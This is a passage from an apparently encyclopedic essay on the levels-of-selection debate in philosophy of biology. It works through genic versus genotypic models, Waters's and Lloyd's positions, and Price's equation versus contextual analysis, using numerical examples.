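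The table also bears on a later argument that the two kinds of model make different predictions. In 2006, the philosopher Robert Brandon and the biologist Frederik Nijhout argued that selection disappears from the genic model once S reaches its settled frequency, so the model predicts that only chance will change the frequency afterwards. The genotype model predicts that selection will push it back. *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2014) is a reply to their argument. The arithmetic suggests that the models need not disagree. If chance raises S from 11.1% to 15%, its average fitness under random mating falls to 0.88 while that of A rises to 0.915, so the genic model also predicts that S will decline. The allelic environments also show that selection continues even when the averages are equal.

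### Where Waters draws the line

In *Tempered Realism about the Force of Selection*, the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters (1991) gave a more general argument, rejecting two assumptions he attributed to realists. One is that every selection process has a single correct list of the forces at work and the level at which each acts. The other is Sober's requirement about causes. Waters still held that selection is a real force acting on a target. A model can therefore be wrong about that force, for instance by treating a harmless colour as the reason that animals die.

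Waters's central argument starts from the fact that any model of selection separates the things under selection from their environment. If we draw the line around a pair of alleles, an AS pair faces an environment that contains malaria, and its chance of survival is 1. If we draw the line around one allele, an S faces an environment that contains malaria and a neighbouring A, and its chance of survival is also 1. Waters took the two figures to mean different things. The first is about how well a gene pair does "in a less inclusive environment", and the second is about how well a single gene does "in a genetic environment". The partner allele has moved from one side of the line to the other, but both models include it and make survival depend on it.

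The same procedure works for the *t* allele in house mice, with more steps. We first ask whether a copy of *t* is paired with another *t* or a normal allele. We then ask whether the mouse carrying it is male or female, because *t* distorts inheritance and causes sterility only in males. Finally, we ask which alleles the males around it in the breeding group carry, because a copy of *t* in a fertile female is unlikely to be passed on if all those males are sterile. The overall fitness of *t* is the average of its fitness in each combination of these environments, weighted by how often copies of *t* occur there. Lewontin saw selection at three levels in this case, while Waters's genic selectionist sees several selection processes at one level, each in a different genetic environment. Waters insisted that the extinction of groups matters just as much on this account, so a genic selectionist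 still has to find out whether it happens.

Waters's second paper, *Why Genic and Multilevel Selection Theories Are Here to Stay* (2005), uses James Woodward's theory of causation to explain how two such models can both be right. Roughly, Woodward holds that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The size of a ball in Sober's toy is therefore a real cause of where it ends up, while its colour is a pseudocause. But we can describe a ball's size by its diameter or by its circumference. Nobody can change one without changing the other, so it would be odd to argue about which of them really stopped the ball at a particular disc. According to Waters, the genic and genotype models likewise describe the same real causes in different ways, and neither mistakes a pseudocause for a cause.

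We can apply this to a single child with one A allele and one S allele. If a doctor replaced the S with an A before birth, the child's chance of survival would drop from 1 to 0.9. We can describe this as changing a genotype from AS to AA, or as changing an allele from S to A in an environment that contains another A. The doctor would have made one change with one effect, and both descriptions would identify a real cause by Woodward's standard.

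The comparison works only when both descriptions are complete. A ball's diameter is enough to calculate its circumference, but knowing that a newborn carries an S allele is not enough to determine its genotype without also knowing the other allele. The analogy is therefore a good defence of a genic account that includes allelic environments, but a poor defence of the simple account, which assigns each gene one average fitness.

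### Translating between individuals and groups

For groups, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) give the most exact version of the argument in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*. They proved that models that assign fitness to groups are mathematically equivalent to models that assign it only to individuals.

Take a group of *n* organisms, of which *i* are altruists. An individualist describes it with two numbers, which both depend on *i*: aᵢ is the number of offspring of each altruist, and sᵢ is the number of offspring of each selfish member. Someone who prefers the multilevel description also uses two numbers. Gᵢ is the group's total output of offspring, and pᵢ is the share of those offspring who are altruists. If parents and offspring are always of the same type, the individual numbers give the group numbers:

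```
Gᵢ = i × aᵢ + (n − i) × sᵢ
pᵢ = i × aᵢ / Gᵢ
```

In a group that contains both types, one can also go the other way:

```
aᵢ = pᵢ × Gᵢ / i
sᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) × Gᵢ / (n − i)
```

In the example of two groups of ten, each altruist in group A had 16 offspring and each selfish member had 18. The group's output is 8 × 16 + 2 × 18 = 164, and the altruists' share is 128/164, or 78.0%. A biologist who knew only the group's output and the altruists' share could multiply them to get 128 altruistic offspring, then divide by the eight altruistic parents to get 16 each. Dividing the remaining 36 offspring between the two selfish parents gives 18 each. The two descriptions therefore contain the same information. Given the number of groups of each composition, either is enough to calculate that altruists will make up 148 of the 280 offspring across both groups.

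Which pair of numbers is more basic may depend on how someone collected the data. A field biologist who tags animals and counts their young measures aᵢ and sᵢ. A microbiologist who grows mixed cultures in test tubes and counts each type of cell at the end measures Gᵢ and pᵢ. Gildenhuys complains that Sober and Wilson never use a value for the fitness of a group. The translation supplies one, 164, although it counts offspring individuals rather than offspring groups.

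Each description is more convenient for some questions. With the group numbers, we can see at a glance why altruism spreads: group A has a much larger output than group B, and the altruists' share falls only slightly within each. We would have to calculate this from the individual numbers. But the individual numbers make it easier to tell whether an altruist in group A would benefit from becoming selfish. Its group would then contain seven altruists, so we compare a₈, which is 16, with s₇, which is 17, and see that it would benefit. With the group numbers alone, we would first have to find the output of a group with seven altruists (156) and the altruists' share of it (67.3%), and then work back to the 17. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the descriptions and, as Robert Wilson notes, call their view "gestalt-switching pluralism".

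However, the multilevel description is not always available. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions* (2006), Godfrey-Smith considers populations in which organisms interact with their neighbours but do not form separate groups. In a long row of plants, for example, each plant might help only the plants on either side of it. Each plant's neighbourhood then overlaps with the next, so no division of the row into separate groups would keep every plant with all its partners. Altruism can evolve in such a population, but Godfrey-Smith argues that multilevel terms do not properly describe it. This is a reason not to infer from the equivalence that every population contains groups. Which descriptions are correct depends on how the population is organised, though sometimes more than one is.

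Sterelny, another conventionalist, also treated some cases differently. He later argued that most groups are simply part of their members' social environment, but that groups integrated enough to resemble organisms are real vehicles. He was therefore a realist about some groups, and he did not treat individuals and groups as equal alternatives in the remaining cases.

Robert Wilson objects to inferring a single process from shared mathematics. The biologists Lee Dugatkin and Hudson Kern Reeve argued in 1994 that if individual, genic and group selection can all be represented by one condition on gene frequencies, they cannot be fundamentally different. Wilson replies that mathematical models represent only some aspects of the things they describe. The same decision theory can describe people, organisations and insect societies without these being fundamentally alike. He is right that the inference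 fails as a general rule, but his example involves different systems that fit one theory, whereas Kerr and Godfrey-Smith translate between two descriptions of the same organisms with the same offspring. To resist their conclusion, a realist would have to identify something about those organisms that one description leaves out.

### Lloyd's objection

In 1990, Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters wrote that asking about the real unit of selection was "an exercise in muddled metaphysics", and that biologists and philosophers could turn to more serious projects. Lloyd argues that their genic models depend on answers to the questions they dismissed.

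Lloyd's evidence comes from how people build these models. To calculate the fitness of A in the sickle-cell case, Sterelny and Kitcher multiply the survival rates of whole genotypes, AA and AS, by how often A has each partner. For the *t* allele, Lewontin and his colleague Leslie Dunn found that *t* was rarer in wild populations than they expected, even after allowing for its advantage in sperm and the sterility of males with two copies. Because they knew that house mice tend to breed in small groups, they investigated the extinction of groups and found that it had a substantial effect. Only then could anyone add "a group in which every male is sterile" to the list of a gene's environments. Lloyd asks how Waters would have known to include it.

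Lloyd also notes that Sterelny and Kitcher propose Brandon's screening off as a way to find the environments that matter, while Waters proposes her own additivity test. Realists developed both methods to identify interactors. By proposing them, the genic selectionists take a position, without defending it, in a debate they claim to have left behind.

Lloyd concludes that the interactors have disappeared in name only. Genic selectionists use "a layer of a gene's environment" for what multilevel theorists call a group that interacts with its surroundings. The group has the same effect on the outcome under either name, and no new genic cause replaces it. In her view, the genic account is a translation of the hierarchical one, not an independent causal account. She makes the same objection to Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, whose individualist numbers depend on the composition of the group from the start.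 But she allows that genic and higher-level accounts may both be correct in a few cases of the kind Dawkins described in *The Extended Phenotype*.

Lloyd adds an early form of Lewontin's argument that gene frequencies are not dynamically sufficient. Weighting a gene's fitness in different allelic environments requires the frequencies of genotypes, if only to check that mating is random. The only alternative would be to measure each gene's fitness again in every generation, which would give a series of unconnected models and no predictions. But she also says that genotype models need information about single genes, because calculating the next generation requires knowing how a parent's two alleles separate into sperm or eggs. If each model needs information from the other's level, this dependence does not show which model identifies the real unit.

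The rest of Lloyd's objection refutes the claim that biologists can stop looking for interactors, since without that work there would be nothing to translate. It also makes Sterelny and Kitcher's denial that targets of selection exist hard to accept, because their models need the same organisms and groups under other names. It is weaker against Waters's claim about where to draw the line, because a description derived from another can still be correct. If someone measures a tree's circumference with a tape and calculates its diameter from the result, the diameter is no less real for being calculated, and it is still correct to say that the tree is too wide to fit through a gate.

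Waters replied along these lines. He argued that genic and multilevel selectionists accept the same causes at higher and lower levels, and that both use information from several levels, but that they "parse" the causes differently, dividing them in different ways between the things under selection and their environments. He also retracted an earlier sentence that had favoured the gene. This makes his pluralism more even-handed than Sterelny and Kitcher's, because it no longer gives descriptions in terms of genes any special standing.

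In a rejoinder, *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*, Lloyd and colleagues (2005) welcome his agreement that only one cause operates in these models. They also grant that both kinds of model draw on several levels, but they deny that the models divide causes differently, and they call parsing an idea "in search of an example". Both sides now agree on the survival rates, on the need to study organisms and groups, and on the effects of swapping one allele for another. They still disagree about whether calling an allele part of a genotype makes a different claim about the world from calling it part of another allele's environment.

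## Whether rival descriptions of one process state different facts

Part of the disagreement is about words. In a 2011 discussion of Okasha's book, Sober argued that conventionalists had not paid attention to what realists mean by group, individual and genic selection. Realists reserve "individual selection" for differences between members of the same group, while many conventionalists use it for the overall difference across the metapopulation.

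In the two groups of ten, individual selection therefore favours selfishness in the realists' sense, because altruists have fewer offspring than the selfish members of their own group. It favours altruism in the other sense, because altruists average 14.8 offspring across the two groups, compared with 13.2 for selfish organisms. Both statements follow from the table.

The two meanings of "individual selection" differ more sharply in other cases. Suppose group A consisted only of altruists and group B only of selfish members, so that each altruist had 18 offspring and each selfish organism 10. A realist would say there is no individual selection here, since no organism does better or worse than the other members of its group. Someone using the other meaning would say individual selection is very strong. The two agree about what happens in the population and differ only in what they mean by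 the term.

### What is left after the translation

Some individualists do not rely on the overall average, a practice Sober and Wilson call a fallacy. *Pluralism, realism and the units of selection* (Boucher 2020) discusses an account by Sterelny and Paul Griffiths that takes groups into account. They imagine a population of beavers in which some help to build dams and others only enjoy the benefits. A beaver's fitness depends on whether it builds and whether it lives among builders. Idlers among builders are the fittest, followed by builders among builders, idlers among idlers, and builders among idlers. However, most beavers that live among builders are builders themselves, so the fittest kind is rare, and so is the least fit. Builders can therefore do better on average, which the account explains by whether individual beavers live among builders or idlers.

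The two groups of ten have the same structure. Together they contain four kinds of organism: two organisms with 18 offspring each, eight with 16, eight with 12 and two with 10.

Sober and Wilson reply that such an account still cannot answer what they call the basic question about group selection, whether a trait can evolve by benefiting whole groups when it is useless or disadvantageous within each of them. This reply looks weak. Anyone who knows those four numbers, and how many organisms there are of each kind, can work out how altruists fare within each group, how many offspring each group has, and that altruism spreads. The individualist has all the information the question seems to require, but declines to add that selection acted on the groups. As Boucher points out, the two accounts still differ on what the interactors are, what bears fitness, and what any resulting adaptations belong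 to. Any factual dispute that remains after the translation has to be about those attributions.

### Groups depend on their members

According to one quick argument, selection must really act on individuals. Two groups cannot differ in their proportion of altruists unless their members differ. Philosophers say that a group's properties supervene on those of its members, meaning that the members' properties determine the group's. If so, the argument goes, the members also do all the causing, and "group selection" is only a name for what happens to individuals.

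Okasha replies that this argument proves too much. An organism's properties supervene on those of its cells in the same way, and a cell's on those of its molecules. The argument would therefore rule out selection on organisms as well as groups, and on everything else above the level of the smallest particles. People who use it against groups generally want to stop at the organism or the gene, but supervenience gives them no reason to stop there.

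Supervenience also fails to separate cases that both sides want to separate. The speed of Williams's fast herd supervenes on the speed of its deer, and the proportion of altruists in group A supervenes on which members are altruists. But a slow deer gains nothing by joining the fast herd, while an altruist gains a great deal by joining group A. Supervenience cannot be what makes the herd's success a by-product, because it holds for the altruists' group too.

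There are 45 ways to choose eight altruists from the ten organisms in group A, and the group has 164 offspring in each case. Its output depends on how many of its members are altruists, not on which ones. That some particular eight must make up the number would be a strange reason to deny that the number matters.

The argument is right that group selection is nothing more than organisms and their interactions, so a complete description of which organisms live together and what they do to each other leaves nothing out. Conventionalists can use this point, but it doesn't favour individual-level descriptions, because a description of which organisms live together is already a description of groups.

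### Okasha's three sources of pluralism

In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha considered three reasons for thinking that there may be no fact about the level of selection. One is doubt about causation in general. If there are no objective facts about what causes what, there are none about the level at which a trait causes success. But this doubt is not specific to levels, and someone who accepts it should be just as unsure whether hearts spread because they pump blood or because they make a thumping sound. Most conventionalists do not want to go that far, and Waters, Sterelny and Kitcher all write freely about the causes of survival.

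Another reason for conventionalism is that nature is not always sorted into levels. In a row of plants that help their neighbours, or a loose troop of baboons, it may be unclear whether there is a group for selection to act on. This is a good reason to expect unclear cases, but it supports conventionalism less than it first seems to, because a case can be unclear without both descriptions being correct. Boucher cites siphonophores, sea creatures that Stephen Jay Gould took to be objectively intermediate between organisms and colonies. A conventionalist about the baboon troop holds that we may call it an interactor, or deny that it is one, and be entirely correct either way. Someone who thinks the troop is a borderline interactor would say that neither description is entirely correct.

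Most conventionalists rely on the remaining argument, that the mathematics is interchangeable. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed how to calculate the group numbers from the individual numbers and back again. Okasha did not think such results were enough on their own, because realists are asking about causes, and two equations can give the same numbers when only one of them represents the causes. Dugatkin and Reeve claimed that models of kin, group, individual and genic selection are all equivalent, but Lloyd and colleagues challenge that claim. The equivalence does hold for the two groups of ten, so a realist needs to identify a cause in that case that one description gets wrong.

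### What an intervention would change

Whether there is such a cause depends partly on what counts as a cause. Waters adopted Woodward's account, on which a cause is something we can alter to change the effect. An altruist in group B would have one more offspring if we made it selfish, and seven more if it changed places with a selfish member of group A. On this account, then, the organism's own behaviour and the group it is in are both causes of its success.

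Individualists and multilevel theorists expect the same result from every exchange of group members, which seems to favour Waters. Woodward's account supplies enough facts about causes to show that the fast herd and the altruistic group are different kinds of case, but no further test for whether an organism's companions are part of the thing selected or part of its surroundings. It doesn't help the argument from supervenience either, because nobody could change the number of altruists in a group while keeping every member the same, so no experiment could separate the effect of that number from the effects of the individual members.

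If rival models disagreed about what happens, observation could decide between them. Brandon and Nijhout (2006), in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, claimed to have found such a disagreement. Their argument concerns genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs because a finite population passes on only a sample of its genes. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, and *p* is the frequency of A. Aa organisms have a fitness of 1, while AA and aa organisms both have a fitness of 1 − *s*. Selection then tends to bring *p* to 50%. To judge whether selection or drift matters more, geneticists use 4N*s*, where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of organisms that breed. Brandon and Nijhout counted selection as dominant when 4N*s* is at least 10, and drift as dominant when it is at most 0.1.

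They then applied the same limits to the genic model. It uses a different coefficient, *s\**, which measures how far the average fitness of A falls short of that of a:

```
s* = s(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s)
```

With *s* = 0.1 and N = 1,000, 4N*s* is 400, so selection strongly dominates drift in the genotype model. But *s\** shrinks as A approaches 50%. 4N*s\** is about 83 when A is at 60%, 8.4 at 51%, and zero at 50%. This is why Brandon and Nijhout thought the genic model wrongly implies that drift determines the next step from 50%.

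The philosopher Naftali Weinberger answers them in *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?*. He argues that to call selection "dominant" is to put a label on a prediction, and that the label predicts nothing further. Suppose we say that Sara runs "much faster" than Mike if she is faster by at least 1 kilometre per hour. If we switch to miles, the limit has to become 0.62. Someone who kept the number 1 might deny that Sara is much faster, but would expect the same result in a race. The genic coefficient is also on a different scale, so its limits have to change. For frequencies above 50%, Weinberger's limits make selection dominant when

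```
s* ≥ (2p − 1) / (0.4N + p − 1)
```

At 51%, the right side is about 0.00005 and *s\** is 0.0021, about forty times larger, so selection dominates on the genic model too. At exactly 50%, *s\** is zero however large *s* is, so we cannot tell from the genic coefficient which process dominates.

The predictions support Weinberger. From 51%, both models give an expected frequency of 50.95% in the next generation. From 50%, both give 50%, with chance typically moving the frequency about one percentage point in either direction. Brandon and Nijhout insisted that the real difference was that only the genotype model describes selection as actively maintaining the 50%. That may make it the better explanation, even though both models predict the same frequencies.

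### When averages hide a fact

Weinberger still thinks the genotype model is more informative, because different sets of genotype fitnesses can produce the same genic fitnesses. In an example he takes from Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei, the genic fitnesses could come from an advantage of the mixed genotype (Aa) or from genotype fitnesses that change with frequency. A simple invented case works the same way. In population 1, Aa organisms always survive best. In population 2, whichever version of the gene is rarer has the advantage, and Aa never has a higher fitness than both other genotypes. The entries are chances of survival.

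| | AA | Aa | aa | Average for A | Average for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, A at 50% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Population 2, A at 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Population 1, A at 60% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Population 2, A at 60% | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The averages for A and a are the same in both populations, and so are the expected changes in gene frequency. But when A is at 50%, population 1 loses 10% of its AA and aa organisms and none of its Aa organisms, whereas population 2 loses 5% of every genotype. A biologist could tell the populations apart by counting the dead of each genotype, but not from the genic averages alone.

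So two descriptions can agree on every gene frequency while one of them omits a biological fact. This is an objection to a genic account that uses only averages, but not to Waters's allelic environments, because sorting the copies of A by partner would reveal the difference between the populations. Weinberger similarly distinguishes models that use only *s\** from the translations of Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, which retain the information about genotypes. Brandon and Nijhout's argument concerned the models, so even a successful version of it would not have refuted the translations.

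### Global and local pluralism

A conventionalist might hold that there is never a fact about the level of selection (global pluralism), or only that sometimes there is no such fact (local pluralism). Boucher argues that combining either view with realism is unstable, and that one has to choose between conventionalism and realism.

Sober and Wilson defend both unit pluralism and model pluralism. In practice, they accept an individualist account as a way of describing group selection but reject it if its author denies that the groups were selected. A genic selectionist could likewise accept group selection as a way of describing selection on genes. Both would call themselves pluralists while disagreeing completely about which account the others are versions of. Boucher calls this "pluralism in name only", and the criticism seems fair. A realist can consistently allow several useful notations,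 but conventionalists are asking for a much larger concession.

Sterelny and Griffiths combine the two views differently, holding that organisms are interactors as a matter of fact, and probably ant colonies too, because their parts are so closely integrated. They think we may adopt an "interactor stance" towards baboon troops and beaver families when it is useful. Boucher compares this to saying that electrons exist but that there is no fact about whether protons do. If baboon troops are not really interactors, the individualist is right about them, and treating them as interactors is just a useful fiction.

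A subject can contain both facts and free choices. In special relativity, there is a fact about which of two events came first if light could have travelled from one to the other. If it could not, the order depends on the observer's frame of reference, and no frame is the correct one. Physicists can consistently treat some temporal order as absolute and some as relative because they have an exact rule for telling the two kinds of case apart.

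A local pluralist about selection needs a rule of that kind. Degree of integration would not work as the rule, because it would make baboon troops borderline interactors, and a borderline case is vague rather than a matter of convention. A better candidate is whether the descriptions can be translated into each other. If we can calculate the group numbers and the individual numbers from each other, and both descriptions imply the same results for every intervention, the choice between them could be a matter of convention. If a group's success is not measured by how many individuals it produces, there may be nothing to translate, and one could be a realist about that case without being a realist about the rest. Boucher's charge therefore seems right about the version that Sterelny and Griffiths defended, but too strong if applied to every mixed view.

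### Three questions about one case

Someone can also be a realist about some questions and a conventionalist about others in the same case. Sober distinguished three questions: whether group selection is occurring, whether it is stronger than individual selection, and how much of the evolutionary change is due to each. These correspond to three grades of realism, since someone may think that the first has a factual answer but doubt that the last does.

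Suppose the two groups of ten had seven and three altruists instead of eight and two. Under the same rules, each altruist has 15 offspring and each non-altruist 17 in the first group, compared with 11 and 13 in the second. The first group has 156 offspring in total and the second 124, and altruists' share of the metapopulation falls from 50% to 49.3%. Group selection in the realist's sense is occurring, because the group with more altruists has more offspring and its composition is the reason. But individual selection is stronger, because altruism declines. With eight and two altruists, group selection was stronger, because altruism spread. When the two kinds of selection oppose each other and offspring resemble their parents exactly, the direction of the overall change shows which is stronger without measuring either. It does not show this when both favour the same trait.

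An answer to the third question, how much each level of selection changed a trait's frequency, also answers the other two. If group selection raised the frequency by five percentage points and individual selection lowered it by two, then group selection was occurring and was stronger. An answer to the second question, which level was stronger, settles whether group selection was occurring only if group selection was stronger. If individual selection was stronger, group selection may have been weak or absent. We cannot infer the strength of group selection just from knowing that it was occurring.

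Doubts about the third question therefore need not extend to the others. If several ways of dividing a change between levels were equally good, a realist could give up the claim that an exact share of the change is due to the groups and still hold that groups made a difference. This position would fail, however, if the methods also disagreed about whether group selection was present at all.

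## Dividing evolutionary change between levels

Biologists have two standard methods for calculating how much of the change in a trait is due to each level. Both divide the same covariance between fitness and trait, so their totals always match. For the two groups of ten, individual selection reduces altruism and group selection increases it under both methods, but the amounts differ. This difference is a problem only for a realist who thinks each level has an exact share. In other cases, groups contribute to the change under one method but not the other, so the choice of method also affects whether group selection seems present.

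### Price's equation applied twice

Price's own method begins by treating whole groups as the ancestors. Let Wₖ be the average number of offspring per member in group *k*, and Zₖ the group's average trait, which in the example is its share of altruists. W and Z without a subscript are still the averages for the whole population. If all groups are the same size, the equation for groups is

```
W ΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ) + E(Wₖ ΔZₖ)
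```

The covariance here runs across groups, so it is positive when groups with more altruists have more offspring per member. The other term contains the changes inside groups. From the group's point of view these look like errors in transmission, because a group with 80% altruists leaves offspring of whom only 78% are altruists. But we can apply Price's equation again to the members of each group. If offspring always match their parents, a group's average changes only because some members leave more offspring than others:

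```
Wₖ ΔZₖ = Covₖ(w, z)
```

Covₖ is the covariance among the members of group *k*. Substituting it into the equation for groups gives the two-level Price equation:

```
W ΔZ = Cov(Wₖ, Zₖ)  +  E[Covₖ(w, z)]
       between groups    within groups
```

In the example, group A is 80% altruists and its members average 16.4 offspring, while group B is 20% altruists and its members average 11.6. The average of Wₖ times Zₖ is therefore (16.4 × 0.8 + 11.6 × 0.2)/2 = 7.72. Subtracting the product of the overall averages, 14 × 0.5 = 7, gives a between-group term of 0.72. Within group A, the average of *w* times *z* is 12.8, so the within-group term is 12.8 − 16.4 × 0.8 = −0.32. Within group B, the average is 2, and the term is again 2 − 11.6 × 0.2 = −0.32. Dividing by the average fitness of 14 gives +0.0514 between groups and −0.0229 within them. Apart from rounding, these add up to the rise of 0.0286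 in the altruists' share.

The same step works for further levels, such as cells within organisms. It also works for arbitrary groups, because, as Frank notes, the label *k* need not have any spatial or biological meaning. If a zoologist sorted deer by odd and even tag numbers, and more of the fast deer happened to have odd tags, the "between groups" term would be positive even though the tags had no effect on any deer.

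### Contextual analysis

Contextual analysis starts from individuals and treats the group as part of each individual's circumstances. It uses a regression, which is an equation fitted to data so that it predicts one quantity from others as closely as possible. Here it predicts an organism's number of offspring from its own trait and its group's average:

```
w = α + β₁z + β₂Zₖ + e
```

The constant α is a baseline. β₁ is the predicted difference in number of offspring between two organisms whose own traits differ by one unit but whose groups have the same average. β₂ is the predicted difference between two organisms with the same trait whose groups' averages differ by one unit. The last term, *e*, is the error in the prediction for a given organism.

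Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, shows how this fits into Price's equation. We put the right-hand side in place of *w* in the covariance:

```
Cov(w, z) = β₁ Cov(z, z) + β₂ Cov(Zₖ, z) + Cov(e, z)
          = β₁ Var(z)    + β₂ Var(Zₖ)
            individual     group
```

The constant drops out because it does not vary, and the error drops out because fitting a regression makes the errors uncorrelated with *z*. The covariance of *z* with itself is its variance, Var(*z*), which measures how spread out its values are. The covariance of *z* with the group averages equals the variance of those averages, because members' departures from their group's average sum to zero within each group.

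The two-group example needs no fitting, since its rule for offspring already has this form, with a β₁ of −2 and a β₂ of 10. The variance of *z* is 0.25 and that of the group averages is 0.09, which gives −0.5 for individuals and +0.9 for groups. Dividing by 14, we get:

| | Individual part | Group part | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's division | −0.0229 | +0.0514 | +0.0286 |
| Contextual analysis | −0.0357 | +0.0643 | +0.0286 |

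The gap comes from the offspring that altruists give up. Eight of the ten members of group A give up 2 each, an average loss of 1.6 per member, while the average loss in group B is 0.4. These losses reduce group A's lead over group B from 6 offspring per member to 4.8. The group part of Price's division reflects the lead of 4.8. The group part in contextual analysis reflects the 6, because contextual analysis counts every altruist's whole loss as an individual effect, including the part that makes group A less productive.

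We can see how little separates the two by writing the rule for offspring in two ways:

```
w = 10 − 2z + 10Zₖ
w = 10 − 2(z − Zₖ) + 8Zₖ
```

These are the same equation, and both are true of all twenty organisms. In the upper line, *z* measures an organism's own altruism. In the lower line, *z* − Zₖ measures how much more altruistic it is than its group. The lower line leads to Price's figures, and the upper line to those of contextual analysis. The 10 describes how an organism would do in a more altruistic group if its own behaviour stayed the same, and the 8 describes how it would do if its own altruism rose along with the group's. Both answers are correct, and no experiment could show that only one of them measures what groups contributed. For this example, it is hard to see what further fact could make +0.0643 the true share and +0.0514 a mistake.

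Field biologists face a similar choice. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* uses 19 years of records to study how animals' social ties affect selection. It measures each individual's ties relative to its own group, but compares group features across all groups and years. The paper warns that contextual analysis is sensitive to such choices of scale, and advises basing them on the ecological processes that produce selection.

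### Where Price's method misleads

Williams's example of two deer herds makes it harder to treat the choice as free. Suppose each herd has ten deer, with eight fast deer in one herd and two in the other. A fast deer leaves 9 offspring and a slow deer leaves 2, whichever herd it lives in. The overall average is 5.5 offspring per deer, and the share of fast deer rises by 0.318, from 0.5 to 0.818.

The herds average 7.6 and 3.4 offspring per member. Price's division gives 0.204 within herds and 0.115 between them, so it attributes more than a third of the change to selection between groups. In contextual analysis, β₁ is 7 and β₂ is zero, so it attributes the whole change of 0.318 to individual selection. Contextual analysis seems right here, because a slow deer that moved to the fast herd would still leave 2 offspring. The difference in the herds' average output is a cross-level by-product of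 differences between deer.

*The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* therefore used contextual analysis to study aggressive mating. The study compared each male's fitness with his own aggression and with the average aggression in his pool. It counted group selection as present only if the average explained some of a male's fitness beyond what his own aggression explained.

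Applying Price's method only to groups whose members affect each other's fitness would exclude the deer, but it would not remove by-products from the remaining groups. If the deer in each herd also warned each other of predators, the herds would qualify as groups, and the between-group term would again include the advantage that each fast deer gets from its own speed.

### Where contextual analysis misleads

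In other cases the group's output is fixed. Suppose plants grow in two patches of ten, and each patch has room for 100 offspring. A vigorous plant fills twice as many of these places as a weak one. One patch has eight vigorous plants and the other has two.

| | Patch with eight vigorous plants | Patch with two vigorous plants |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring of each vigorous plant | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| Offspring of each weak plant | 5.6 | 8.3 |
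| Total offspring | 100 | 100 |

Biologists call this soft selection. Individuals compete within their group for shares of a fixed total, and all groups have the same output. The vigorous plants' share of the population rises from 50% to 61.1%. In Price's division, this whole increase of 0.111 is within groups because the patches do not differ in output.

Contextual analysis gives a different result. Vigour adds 5.6 offspring in one patch and 8.3 in the other, so β₁ is the average, 6.94. Since the patches have equal output, β₂ must be −6.94 to offset the advantage of having more vigorous members. The individual part is then +0.174 and the group part is −0.0625, so contextual analysis attributes a loss to selection between groups even though the groups do equally well.

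Krupp describes Okasha's example of alleles competing within organisms. Suppose every organism has the same number of offspring, but allele A gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs of organisms that also carry B. A copy of A then does better when paired with B than with another A. Because its success depends on its partner, contextual analysis shows selection among organisms, even though all of them are equally fit.

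The biologist Charles Goodnight defends the result, arguing that selection among groups does act in such cases and exactly cancels the effect that selection within groups would otherwise have on the groups' output. Krupp replies that the fixed resource explains why the groups are equal, so we need not suppose a second process that cancels the first. Krupp seems right about the patches, since each would yield 100 offspring whatever grew in it.

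But β₂ does measure a real effect of a plant's companions on its success. If a vigorous plant from the crowded patch changed places with a weak plant from the other, it would have 15.4 offspring instead of 11.1, because it would face weaker competitors. An altruist's success also depends on its companions. Here, though, the groups' outputs do not differ, and the realists' own definition of group selection requires that they do.

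### The search for a third method

Okasha compared the two methods in his 2006 book and on balance preferred contextual analysis, because it does not count by-products as group selection. But soft selection led him to doubt that either method was right in every case, or that a fully general solution existed. Sober replied in his 2011 discussion of the book that two imperfect methods do not show that there is no fact to measure, since a third method might succeed where both fail.

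An obvious criterion for group selection would require both a difference in output between groups and a nonzero β₂. It would classify the cases so far correctly. The herds fail because β₂ is zero, the patches fail because their outputs are equal, and the two groups of ten pass.

This candidate fails in another of Okasha's cases. Organisms with two A alleles leave 16 copies of the gene, those with two Bs leave 8, and those with one of each leave 12, of which 8 are A and 4 are B. Selection therefore acts both within mixed organisms, where A leaves more copies than B, and among organisms, where those with more As have more offspring. But every A leaves 8 copies whatever its partner, and every B leaves 4. The copies an A gains at the expense of a B exactly offset those it loses by being in a less fertile organism. So β₂ is zero, and by contextual analysis there is no selection among organisms.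 Price's method does better here, attributing half of the change to each level if both alleles are equally common and mating is random.

This case has the same numerical pattern as the herds of deer, where fitness also depends only on an individual's own type. One could choose the numbers so that the two sets of records were identical. A formula that uses only each member's type, group and number of offspring must then give the same answer for both, which will be wrong for one of them. Sober may be right that another method exists, but it would need information about how the offspring came about.

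The swap test for by-products also fails here, because an allele leaves the same number of copies in any body. To detect the organism's effect, a geneticist would have to intervene on one of the two processes. If she made the division of copies fair, an A would leave 8 copies in a body with another A but only 6 in a mixed body, and this difference would reveal the effect. No such effect would appear with the deer. Biologists can therefore discover whether the higher level contributed, but not from the records alone.

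A third way of dividing the change avoids the question of levels. It uses the average altruism of an organism's companions, leaving out the organism itself, instead of the group's average. In the two groups of ten, this splits the 0.0286 into −0.0179 from an organism's own altruism and +0.0464 from its companions'. An altruist's own behaviour now reduces its offspring by 1 instead of 2, because the benefit it gives itself counts as its own effect.

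Krupp derives a general form of Hamilton's rule from this kind of regression. A trait increases when

```
r b > c
```

where *c* is the cost of an organism's own trait, *b* is the benefit it gets from its companions' trait, and *r* measures how far its own trait predicts theirs. This is Sober's condition for the spread of altruism in another form. In the example, *c* is 1, *b* is 9 and *r* is 0.289, so the benefit of 2.6 exceeds the cost.

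### Notation and causes

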